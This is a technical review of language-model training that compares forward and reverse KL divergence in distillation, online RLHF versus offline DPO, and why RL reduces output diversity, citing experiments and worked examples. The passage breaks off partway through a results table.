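DAgger is an older method from robotics and control in which an expert labels the situations that the learner itself reaches. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, explain that it addresses a problem with training only on the expert's examples. If a learner trained that way makes errors at a rate ε, its total error over T steps can grow in proportion to εT², because each error leads to unfamiliar situations. Training on the student's text addresses this problem only if the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes. Song and Zheng cite evidence that a teacher's accuracy falls as the student text it must continue gets longer.

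### The entropy identity

Zucchet and Linderman prove that a student trained to convergence with forward KL has a higher average entropy than its teacher, and that the difference equals the remaining KL divergence.

The proof considers what happens when every score in the student's softmax is multiplied by 1 + ε. In one context, let q be the teacher's next-token distribution, p the student's and z_j the student's score for token j. The forward-KL loss, apart from a constant, becomes

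−(1 + ε) Σ q_j z_j + log Σ exp((1 + ε) z_j).

Its derivative at ε = 0 is

Σ p_j z_j − Σ q_j z_j.

A language model can rescale its scores in every context at once by rescaling its last layer. At a stationary point, where no small change to the weights alters the loss to first order, this derivative must therefore average to zero over contexts. Within a context, log p_j differs from z_j only by a constant, so the averages of Σ p_j log p_j and Σ q_j log p_j are also equal. With the signs reversed, these are the student's entropy and its cross-entropy with the teacher. Since cross-entropy is the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL,

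average H(p) = average H(q) + average KL(q || p).

The identity holds even when the student is far from the teacher, and regardless of which model generated the contexts, as long as training treats the contexts as fixed. It holds only on average, so the student's entropy can still be lower than the teacher's in some contexts.

For example, suppose a student cannot tell two prompts apart and has to give both the same distribution over three tokens.

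| | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, first prompt | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Teacher, second prompt | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Best student under forward KL | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.04 |
| Best student under reverse KL | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.68 |

The forward-KL student averages the teacher's probabilities. Its remaining divergence is 0.30 nats, the difference between its entropy and the teacher's. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves a similar result for a student with several teachers, whose forward-KL target is a weighted average of the teachers' distributions. The reverse-KL student averages log-probabilities instead, so a token that is very unlikely for either prompt loses most of its probability. The student therefore favors A, the only token acceptable for both prompts.

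### When reverse KL raises entropy

Reverse KL can be written as −Σ p_j log q_j − H(p), where p is the student's distribution and q is the teacher's. Minimizing the first term moves the student away from tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability, while minimizing the second raises the student's entropy. The first term usually has the stronger effect, but not always. If the student cannot distinguish three prompts, it must use the same distribution for all of them. For each prompt, let the teacher assign probability 0.9 to a different token and 0.05 to each of the other two. Every token then has low teacher probability on two of the three prompts, and a uniform student minimizes both forward and reverse KL. Its entropy is 1.10 nats, compared with the teacher's 0.39.

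Zucchet and Linderman found the same reversal in their shared-matrix toy model, once there were too many contexts or the teacher's distributions were too spread out. They also prove that when the teacher is almost uniform, both directions lead to the same student, with

H(student) − H(teacher) ≈ (1 − h/n)(log d − H(teacher)),

where h is the size of the embeddings, n the number of contexts and d the size of the vocabulary. With their default values of h = 128 and n = 2,048, the student would be 94 percent of the way from the teacher's entropy to that of a uniform distribution.

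For reverse KL, the scaling argument limits how much the student's log-probabilities can vary but does not determine the student's entropy. Zucchet and Linderman never saw reverse KL raise average entropy in the language-model experiments.

### Entropy in language models

Pretraining and SFT both minimize forward KL to the distribution behind the data, so by the identity, a converged model's entropy should equal its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman checked this on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion. Entropy and loss matched closely on the data each model had last been trained on. Larger models had lower loss and therefore lower entropy. After SFT, the two no longer matched on the pretraining data.

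Entropy fell during SFT because the fine-tuning data had low entropy. This is consistent with SFT minimizing forward KL, since the identity compares the model with its target, not with its starting point.

Zucchet and Linderman separated the effects of KL direction and sampling by distilling Qwen3 teachers with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters into a 0.6-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems. For each teacher, they ran all four combinations of forward or reverse KL with text from the teacher or the student, for a total of twelve runs of 800 steps each. Forward KL raised the student's entropy in every run, and reverse KL lowered it. Training on the student's own text led to higher entropy than training on the teacher's, but KL direction had an effect two to three times as large. On-policy distillation therefore tends to produce low-entropy students because it uses reverse KL, and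 the on-policy sampling slightly counteracts this. Each combination had only one run per teacher, but the pattern was the same for all three teachers.

The effect can compound in self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees extra information, such as a correct solution. That information makes the teacher more certain, and any entropy the student loses carries over to later versions of the teacher. When Zucchet and Linderman trained Olmo 3 7B on chemistry questions this way, entropy collapsed under reverse KL. A divergence halfway between forward and reverse KL kept entropy stable, as long as the teacher was a slowly updated average of past students rather than the current student.

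### Which combination is most accurate?

*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* distilled 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teachers into a 0.6-billion-parameter student, training on either the first 128 tokens of each response or up to 4,096. For the 4-billion-parameter teacher, the table gives the student's average response length and its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition math problems.

| Text | Direction | Accuracy, 128 tokens (%) | Length | Accuracy, 4,096 tokens (%) | Length |
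|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Forward | 34.3 | 3,876 | 46.4 | 2,031 |
| Student | Reverse | 42.7 | 2,482 | 47.4 | 8,189 |
| Teacher | Forward | 37.7 | 2,727 | 42.1 | 6,257 |
| Teacher | Reverse | 41.3 | 2,140 | 43.5 | 7,951 |

Averaged across four mathematics benchmarks and both teachers, reverse KL raised accuracy by 3.7 points in the 128-token runs, where the source of the training text made almost no difference. In the 4,096-token runs, reverse KL raised accuracy by only 1.2 points, while student-written text raised it by 3.6. The source may have mattered more in these runs because the student and teacher can diverge more over longer text.

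In the long reverse-KL runs, entropy fell almost to zero and responses ran close to the 8,192-token limit. The students still answered many questions correctly, so they must often have kept writing after reaching the answer. The paper's remedy was to start with short responses and lengthen them only while entropy stayed above a threshold. With the smaller teacher, average accuracy rose from 36.4 to 40.0 percent, and average length fell from 8,185 to 2,688 tokens.

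*Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) also trained on only the beginning of each response. Reverse KL on student text worked best, followed by forward KL on student text. Reverse KL on teacher text helped slightly, and forward KL on teacher text often left the student worse than before training.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, found the opposite ranking of the two directions. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into a 1-billion-parameter student on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, with three runs per setting. Forward KL reached 71 to 73 percent accuracy whichever model wrote the training text and at both learning rates tested. Accuracy with reverse KL ranged from 35 to 72 percent.

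They then generated text from blends of the two models, including blends that exaggerated the differences between them. At the lower learning rate, forward KL's accuracy on an arithmetic task varied by only 5.2 points across the blends. Reverse KL worked much better on student-like text than on teacher-like text, and at the higher learning rate it was unstable. The softmax gradients help explain this. The forward-KL gradient on a token's score always lies between −1 and 1, but the log ratio in the reverse-KL gradient can become very large when a token is likely under the student but has almost no probability under the teacher. They limited the size of each gradient in all these runs, and removing that limit made reverse KL much worse.

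The source of the training text had a clearer effect on harder problems. Students trained on three-number arithmetic puzzles also attempted four-number puzzles, where those that learned from student-like text scored 10 to 15 percent higher under both forward and reverse KL.

In another test, Piskorz and colleagues instructed the teacher to reason in Spanish. Students trained with reverse KL on their own text mostly kept answering in English, while students trained with the other three combinations of divergence and text source switched almost entirely to Spanish. This is probably because the teacher, when given a response that starts in English, still assigns substantial probability to English continuations, and reverse KL lets the student keep those without also learning the Spanish ones.

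### Learning new facts

In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) compared forward and reverse KL on fixed, correct responses. The teacher is a slow-moving average of the student's weights. Its prompt includes the correct response, while the student's prompt contains only the question. One task used questions about news from after the model's training data ended, with reworded versions for training and the originals for testing. The other required the model to call software tools correctly. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

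| Training | Text | New facts (%) | Tool use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.5 | 34.0 |
| Ordinary SFT | Correct responses | 36.8 | 60.8 |
| Forward KL | Correct responses | 38.0 | 66.3 |
| Reverse KL | Correct responses | 11.0 | 55.7 |
| Forward KL | Student's own | 10.3 | 55.7 |

Switching to reverse KL removed most of the gain on new facts, and so did training on the student's own text. On tool use, which the model could already do to some extent, every method produced a large improvement. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, and the gap between forward and reverse KL is about ten of them.

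The two failures on new facts probably have different causes. Before training, the model gives the right name or date very little probability, so the reverse-KL gradient on it is weak. When the student writes the text, it usually gets the answer wrong, and the teacher's probabilities after that may contain little information about the right one. Student text does not always prevent learning, however, since forward KL worked in the random-code experiment by Cho and colleagues whichever model wrote the text.

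The last row of the table comes from a separate method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), so it may differ in other details. The SDFT paper describes the method as using reverse KL, but Zucchet and Linderman point out that its code uses forward KL. Zhu and colleagues also ran it with forward KL, and trying several learning rates helped only slightly.

### Adjusting reverse KL token by token

Some methods keep on-policy reverse KL but change the objective where the teacher is uncertain. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* found that 18.5 percent of a teacher's tokens had an entropy of at least 1 nat, compared with 6.8 percent for a student trained with reverse KL. Adding forward KL where the teacher was uncertain raised pass@8 on mathematics by 1.4 to 5.1 points and average accuracy by 1.0 to 1.8 points for students of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The training text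 came from the student with or without forward KL, so the larger gain in pass@8 supports the view that the direction of KL affects coverage.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation*, instead reweight the two terms of reverse KL:

−λ Σ p_j log q_j − (1 − λ) H(p).

At λ = ½, this is half the ordinary reverse KL. For other values, the best student is proportional to q_j^α, with α = λ/(1 − λ), so λ also changes the target. Li and colleagues set λ to 1 minus the ratio of the teacher's entropy to its maximum, so that the student imitates less strictly where the teacher is unsure.

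This rule makes the target sharper than the teacher unless the teacher's entropy exceeds half the maximum. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a teacher split 60–40 between two tokens gives an α of about 15, and a student trained to the optimum would choose the first token 99.8 percent of the time. The method still beat ordinary reverse KL for all three pairs of models tested, raising average ROUGE-L scores from 18.1 to 21.6, from 24.0 to 25.7, and from 28.4 to 29.6. Because the target changed, these gains are not evidence about which direction of the divergence works better.

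### Why the rankings conflict

The two papers' results differ partly because of how much the student already knew. With reverse KL, a student is slow to learn answers that it almost never gives. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* used general-purpose teachers from the student's own model family. Piskorz and colleagues trained a separate teacher on each task so that it knew more than the student, which made the problem harder for reverse KL. They also used learning rates 20 and 100 times higher than those in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, and reverse KL was much more sensitive to the learning rate than forward KL.

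Sampling temperature can also change how students rank. A lower temperature concentrates sampling on the most likely tokens, which helps a high-entropy student avoid mistakes. In Zucchet and Linderman's experiments, forward KL appeared to reduce accuracy on MATH500 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.6, all twelve trained students scored between 43.0 and 46.3 percent, above the untrained student's 42.9.

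The effect of temperature should increase with response length. If each token has a 0.1 percent chance of ruining the answer, a 100-token response avoids such an error 90 percent of the time, but a 2,000-token response does so only 14 percent of the time. In the main experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, the teachers wrote about 100 tokens per response, and forward KL did well even at temperature 1. On mathematics problems with responses of about 600 tokens, reverse KL on student text gave the best result, although they ran each setting only once.

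Which divergence performs better also depends on the metric. In the 4,096-token runs of *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, reverse KL had higher average accuracy than forward KL but lower pass@k. Piskorz and colleagues likewise found that forward KL gave higher pass@10 when single-attempt accuracy was similar.

The most accurate student may not be the best starting point for further RL. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, a student trained with reverse KL on its own text fell from about 45 to 36 percent on MATH500 during later RL, while one trained the same way with forward KL rose from about 40 to 45 percent. Piskorz and colleagues got their best results after RL from students trained on teacher text, some with forward and some with reverse KL, even though these students scored near zero on the new task before RL.

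## Is online RLHF better than offline DPO because of divergence or sampling?

Sampling explains most of the gap. Online training beats offline training even when both use the same loss, and quite different losses perform about equally well when models train on fresh samples. The direction of the divergence seems to matter more when models train on the same fixed set of responses.

In online RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a reward model learns from human comparisons of responses, then scores new responses that the policy generates. Offline DPO trains the policy directly on the original comparisons. Both use the same human judgments and, in theory, have the same target.

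### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the reward-tilted policy. As in the f-DPO derivation given earlier, they solve for the reward and substitute it into the Bradley–Terry model, where the unknown term β log Z(x) cancels. The resulting loss is

−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]).

The policy's implied reward is β log(π/π_ref). With unlimited comparisons that cover every response, the reward-tilted policy for the true reward minimizes the loss.

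A real dataset leaves much of the policy undetermined. In the running example, suppose people compare only A with C. With enough comparisons, the loss sets the ratio of A to C at 44, as in the target, but it doesn't constrain B. The target, (0.657, 0.328, 0.015), has the same DPO loss as (0.098, 0.900, 0.002). These comparisons would give a reward model no information about B either, but the KL penalty in RL would limit the resulting error in B's probability. If the learned rewards stay between 0 and 1, the RL target gives B between 6 and 33 percent.

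### The gap under a single loss

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same loss, IPO, for online and offline training. IPO is a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios instead of an ever larger one. An 11-billion-parameter preference model labeled four public datasets in place of human judges. The offline policies trained directly on these labels. For the online policies, a 770-million-parameter preference model was trained on the same labels and then judged pairs of responses from the current policy.

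In both cases, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The online policies reached a higher peak on all four datasets, by a wider margin on summarization and helpfulness than on harmlessness and chatbot conversations. They were also generally better at the same KL from the starting model. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline policies but only one configuration for the online ones, so better tuning does not explain the online advantage.

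### Is DPO a forward-KL method?

In *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) attribute RLHF's advantage over DPO to the direction of the divergence. They argue that DPO minimizes forward KL to the reward-tilted policy, while RLHF minimizes reverse KL.

The proof applies to a generalized version of DPO. For each prompt, the SFT model generates K responses, and a reward model gives each one a share proportional to exp(r/β). The policy's implied rewards define a second set of shares, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the two sets. As K goes to infinity, the gradient of this loss approaches that of a forward KL between distributions over whole responses.

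Ordinary DPO is far from this limit. It uses two responses per prompt and marks one as the winner, and the SFT model may not have generated either. In the ordinary loss, β also multiplies the policy's log-ratio, so even in the limit the forward KL involves a blend of policy and reference, proportional to π^β π_ref^(1−β), rather than the policy itself.

Ji and colleagues' method, EXO, compares the same two sets of shares by reverse KL. As K grows, its gradient approaches that of KL-regularized RL, although every response still comes from the SFT model. DPO and EXO would reach the same policy if the model could represent the target. Ji and colleagues argue that it often can't, because to sample from the reward-tilted policy one token at a time, it would have to compute the average of exp(r/β) over every continuation of each token.

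They trained Pythia-2.8B to summarize Reddit posts, using the same reward model for all three methods below. The table gives win rates judged by GPT-4.

| Method | Source of responses | Against SFT model (%) | Against preferred summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized DPO | SFT model | 70.0 | 41.0 |
| EXO | SFT model | 88.5 | 64.0 |
| PPO | Current policy | 77.0 | 52.0 |

EXO beat DPO by 18.5 and 23 points with the same source of responses and the same β, and it beat PPO without using any fresh samples. This is the best evidence that the direction of the KL divergence matters. In a separate test on film reviews, EXO earned a higher reward than DPO at the same KL from the SFT model, so its advantage there did not come simply from moving further from that model.

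The size of the effect is less certain, because the best β for one loss may not be the best for the other. DPO is also sensitive to tuning. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tuned DPO at length on the same summarization task and got much higher scores than two earlier papers had reported.

Tajwar and colleagues classify DPO as mode-seeking and Ji and colleagues classify it as the opposite, but they use "mode" for different things. Ji and colleagues mean peaks of the target distribution, and ask how well a limited model eventually fits them. Tajwar and colleagues mean the responses that are currently most likely under the policy. When a softmax policy lowers a rejected response's score, the other responses gain the lost probability in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely ones gain most. DPO can shift probability toward those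 responses early in training and still approximate a forward-KL fit in the limit.

### Responses missing from the data

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) attributes the gap to data coverage. It proves that a DPO policy can have infinite reverse KL to the reference policy even if its implied rewards are accurate on average over the reference policy's responses.

For example, suppose the running example also has a response D that has zero probability under the reference. Suppose also that the policy's implied rewards for A, B and C, after adding β log Z, are all too low by 0.05. Each of these three responses then has 90 percent of its target probability, and D gets the remaining 10 percent. The policy's reverse KL to the reference is infinite. If D instead had a probability of one in a trillion under the reference, it would add about 2.4 nats to the reverse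 KL. The DPO loss on comparisons among A, B and C does not change, because it depends only on differences between implied rewards.

Measuring the KL divergence in the other direction, as KL(π_ref || π), does not solve the problem. Song and colleagues show that it can also be too large to give any guarantee.

RLHF avoids this failure by computing the penalty on the policy's own responses. If the learned rewards lie between −R and R, the optimal policy's reverse KL is at most 2R/β. The reference therefore needs to cover only policies within that distance, whereas the guarantee for DPO requires it to cover every policy. The limit can still be large. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, it is 20 nats, which allows a response to become hundreds of millions of times as likely as under the reference. χPO, described earlier, addresses this weakness with a chi-squared term.

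Song and colleagues also propose HyPO, which adds a reverse-KL penalty to DPO. HyPO samples new responses from the policy during training but uses them only to estimate the penalty, so they need no labels or rewards. The table gives results for summarizing Reddit posts, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate (%) | KL to reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
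| Pythia-1.4B | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

HyPO improved on DPO but had a lower win rate than PPO achieved in another paper. Some of the improvement may come from stronger regularization, since HyPO adds its penalty to the one implicit in DPO.

Tang and colleagues tested coverage more directly. They saved every pair of responses from an online run, with its label, and trained new offline policies on the saved data. Training in the original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences. Policies trained on the shuffled data saw the same responses and labels, but on three of the four datasets they did little better than ordinary offline training. On the fourth, chatbot conversations, they came close to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, so the responses do not have to come from the latest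 policy, but they should resemble what the policy would currently write.

### When fresh samples help

Tajwar and colleagues varied how many responses they sampled from the policy before each round of updates. With larger batches, the later updates in a round use responses from an older version of the policy.

Their simplest experiment used ten-token responses, a vocabulary of 100 tokens and a known reward. Frequent sampling made learning much faster when the best responses were rare under the reference policy, but helped much less when they were already common.

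They found the same pattern in language models with rewards based on length. When shorter was always better, PPO improved faster with batches of 64 or 128 responses than with 192 or 256. When the ideal length was 203, the average in the dataset, batch size made little difference. The advantage of fresh samples was larger when the preference data also differed from the reference policy's responses. Fresh samples also raised the reward of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences.

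Reusing samples was less harmful than one might expect from these results. PPO could make eight updates on each batch with no loss of performance, probably because it ignores responses whose probabilities have changed too much. A second update on each batch improved best-of-n training, but too many updates made performance worse.

Tajwar and colleagues separately studied the effect of lowering the probability of rejected responses, which they call a negative gradient. Offline DPO, which uses a negative gradient, beat SFT trained on the preferred responses when the best responses were rare, and roughly tied with it when they were common. Online DPO combines the negative gradient with fresh samples. In the length experiments where the best responses were rare, it learned faster than offline DPO and PPO and ended with a better policy.

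Lowering the probability of responses has unpredictable effects when the dataset is fixed. In the AlpacaFarm runs, DPO made both the preferred and the rejected responses less likely, so other responses must have become more likely. Training a larger model, Mistral-7B, on UltraFeedback made the preferred responses more likely. The paired responses in that dataset often come from models of different ability.

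Offline training can shift probability to a response that is absent from its data, as in a three-response example adapted from Song and colleagues. The policy scores the responses using shared features, (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and starts with one third on each. Suppose the data contains only comparisons in which the second response beats the first. Training shifts weight from the first feature to the second, and moving the weights from (1, 1) to (0, 2) gives the responses probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The preferred response has become less likely, and the third response, which was in none of the comparisons, is now the most likely. This generalization is useful if the third response is excellent. If it is bad, offline training provides no way to detect the mistake, whereas an online policy will soon generate the response and the reward model can score it.

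Better responses in a fixed dataset may not help either. Tang and colleagues generated new response pairs with their final online policies, labeled them with the 11-billion-parameter preference model, and trained offline policies on them from the original starting point. The new policies were only slightly better than that starting point, probably because comparing two good responses teaches a policy how they differ but not what makes both good.

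### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues find these explanations puzzling because fresh samples contain no new human judgments. The reward model that labels them was trained on the original comparisons.

They prove that online and offline training have the same optimal policies if optimization is exact and the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions. The first stage of RLHF fits the reward model by maximum likelihood, which minimizes a forward KL from the human comparisons to the model's predicted preferences. DPO does the same with the policy's implied reward, so if both can represent the same rewards, they find the same one. The second stage of RLHF minimizes reverse KL to the policy that this reward implies, which is the DPO policy, so both methods end with the same policy. The result does not depend on the amount or coverage of the data. Song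 and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they assume a limit on the reward model's outputs but not on DPO's implied rewards.

To test whether online and offline training perform equally well in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Both methods used the DPO loss, the same hyperparameters and the same human comparisons. For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. Online training scored 10 to 12 points higher with GPT-4o as the judge, whether training used all the human comparisons or only a fraction.

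This version of online training is only partly online, because the policy writes all its summaries before the update. When Swamy and colleagues replaced the human comparisons with GPT-4o's judgments of the SFT model's summaries, offline training roughly matched one round of online training from the SFT model. A round of online training that started from the offline DPO policy and used its summaries still improved that policy. These results suggest that much of the benefit comes from training on the model's own responses.

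Swamy and colleagues prefer a different explanation: judging a summary is simpler than writing one. On this account, a reward model can learn to judge from relatively few comparisons, and RL then only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO has to learn the more complicated policy directly. In support of this, they found that separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than policies' implied rewards did, even though both started from the same checkpoint and used the same data. Reward models much smaller than the policy also chose among its summaries almost as well as full-sized ones.

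If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. For two-word summaries, a round of online training improved the offline policy by only about 1 point. Online training gave no improvement when the reward was ROUGE-L overlap with a reference summary. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference summary, and a model that knows it can write it as its own answer.

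Other explanations predict these results too. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them. A reward model that cannot learn ROUGE-L also gives poor labels to fresh samples. Tang and colleagues found that preference models identified preferred responses more accurately than policies did, but among offline policies, higher accuracy was not associated with better writing. Their offline policies identified the preferred response 60 to 70 percent of the time, while the online policies did so less than half the time but wrote better responses.

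### Changing the loss and the sampler separately

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied both the loss and how often they updated the model that wrote the training responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with an automatic checker, and on ordinary user requests with a reward model. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the responses. Semi-online DPO replaced that model with the current policy every 5, 10 or 100 training updates. Online DPO and GRPO always used the current policy to write responses.

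The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and GPT-4o-judged scores on two tests of responses to user requests. The AlpacaEval win rates are adjusted for response length.

| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
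| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 updates | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Moving from offline to online DPO raised AlpacaEval scores by 23 points, Arena-Hard by 12 and Math500 by 5. Replacing online DPO with GRPO changed every score by less than 4 points, raising some and lowering others. On mathematics, samples up to 100 updates old worked as well as fresh ones, but training on samples that old was too unstable to use for user requests.

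A different target may account for part of the online advantage. In some runs, Lanchantin and colleagues reset the reference policy whenever they updated the model that writes the responses. Repeated resets weaken the overall pull toward the starting model, so those runs had a different target from offline DPO. The resets also made online DPO on mathematics less likely to collapse into very short responses.

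A short calculation helps explain why the loss matters so little with fresh samples. Suppose the policy has just become the reference and writes two responses. Both implied rewards are zero, so the DPO gradient for the pair is −(β/2)[∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)]. Averaged over random pairs, this becomes

−2β E_π[W(y) ∇log π(y)],

where W(y) is the probability that y beats another response from the same policy. A step against this gradient is an ordinary policy-gradient step with W as the reward. The pairwise versions of EXO and IPO give the same gradient up to a constant factor, because each loss depends only on the gap between implied rewards, and that gap is zero for every pair. The direction of the divergence therefore affects only the size of the first step.

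Offline DPO starts with the same step if its pairs come from the reference policy. As the policy moves away from the reference, the fixed pairs represent it less well, and the choice of loss has more influence on how it changes. This could be why Ji and colleagues found a large difference between DPO and EXO on fixed samples, while Lanchantin and colleagues found little difference between DPO and GRPO on fresh ones. The direction of the KL divergence can help explain why one offline method beats another, but it cannot explain the 10 to 12 points that Swamy and colleagues gained by changing the training responses while keeping the DPO loss.

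## Does reverse KL explain why RL makes outputs less diverse?

Reverse KL explains at most part of the loss of diversity. When rewards are 0 or 1, the target of KL-regularized RL keeps the starting model's correct answers in the same proportions to one another, so a policy that fitted the target well would keep them all. In practice, the KL penalty that preserves those proportions is often tiny or missing, and training then favors whatever the policy already produces most often. SFT can also remove much of a model's variety before RL starts.

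### Measuring the loss of diversity

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) studied each stage of the RLHF pipeline in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They found that RLHF made responses more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts.

For RL with verifiable rewards, much of the evidence comes from pass@k. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) cites Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that base models solve more mathematics and coding problems than their RL-trained versions when k is large. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), 200 steps of RL raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. Pass@64 doesn't always fall, however. In *PRISM* (2026), RL on an SFT checkpoint raised it on mathematics and lowered it on code.

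Pass@k can miss a loss of variety, because a problem counts as solved whether the model has one way to solve it or ten. Rath (2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a forward-KL method, in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*. GRPO's correct solutions were 15 percent less varied in wording, yet neither method consistently scored higher at pass@8 or pass@32 on grade-school problems. On a set of hard problems, the model solved significantly fewer after rejection-sampling fine-tuning than before it, while GRPO made no significant difference.

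Some loss of variety is desirable, since a model that stops making mistakes has fewer kinds of response left. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) separated this effect from narrowing among correct answers in the open Olmo 3 models. When they counted only correct responses, 83 percent of the drop in variety remained on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, but only 38 percent remained on MBPP, a set of programming problems.

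### Is the target itself narrow?

Kruszewski and colleagues argue that RL reduces diversity because reverse KL lets the policy ignore much of the target distribution, which is itself as diverse as the starting model's correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the target is often so narrow that even perfect optimization would produce a narrow policy.

Their argument rests on the ratio between two responses in the reward-tilted policy. Dividing π_ref(y₁) exp(r(y₁)/β)/Z by the same expression for y₂ cancels Z, and taking logarithms gives

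log[π_tilt(y₁)/π_tilt(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β.

Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the higher-reward response becomes e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. At β = 0.1, it becomes only 2.7 times as likely.

When the better response is also the rarer one, β determines which of them the target favors. They are equally likely when

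r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)].

In one of the paper's examples, a response with a reward of 0.75 is about 6.7 times as common under the reference as a response with a reward of 1. The balance point is then β = 0.13. The table shows how the target divides their combined probability.

| β | Common response, reward 0.75 | Rare response, reward 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.15 | 56% | 44% |
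| 0.1 | 35% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.01 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward-KL penalty also tends to give a concentrated target when β is small. If the two equally likely responses in the earlier example were the only ones, the worse one would keep only about 0.5 percent of the probability at β = 0.001, though this is far more than it would keep under reverse KL.

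An automatic checker usually gives all correct answers the same reward, so the last term of the ratio formula is zero and, as in the running example, the ratio stays at its reference value at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues call the resulting target distribution narrow if the reference strongly favors one correct answer. Kruszewski and colleagues call it diverse because it keeps every correct answer that the reference could produce. For 0/1 rewards and small β, they are describing almost the same distribution, but they disagree about whether a diverse model should treat all correct answers equally or keep the reference's proportions.

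A narrow target cannot explain why pass@k falls below the starting model's on the training prompts. With 0/1 rewards, tilting multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, which is at least 1, so the target's pass@k is at least as high as the starting model's for every k. Learned rewards rarely give two responses the same score, so with them the ratio formula does predict a severe loss of variety at small β.

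### Changing the target

GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to choose 1 or 2 uniformly at random, and gave either answer a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. Across a range of β, every ordinary RL run except one ended up producing only a single number. In most of these runs that number was 1, which the starting model was already more likely to produce. The target can explain those runs if the starting model strongly favored 1, but it cannot explain a run that ended up producing only 2.

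Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that all good responses are equally likely in the target. Among the responses in a batch that score above a threshold, it chooses the one most likely under the reference as an anchor, z. Every response y above the threshold then gets the reward

r(z) + β log[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)],

and the rest keep their original rewards. In the running example with β = 0.5, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while B's reward rises to 1.35. The target becomes (0.494, 0.494, 0.011).

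With MARA, many runs on the number task produced 1 and 2 almost equally often, without losing accuracy. MARA changes only the reward, so this is good evidence that the target distribution affects diversity.

The results for open-ended writing are less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model, then sampled ten answers to each test prompt. The table gives the score from a separate reward model, two measures of variety, and the number of functionally distinct answers.

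| Method | Held-out reward | Variety in wording | Variety in meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
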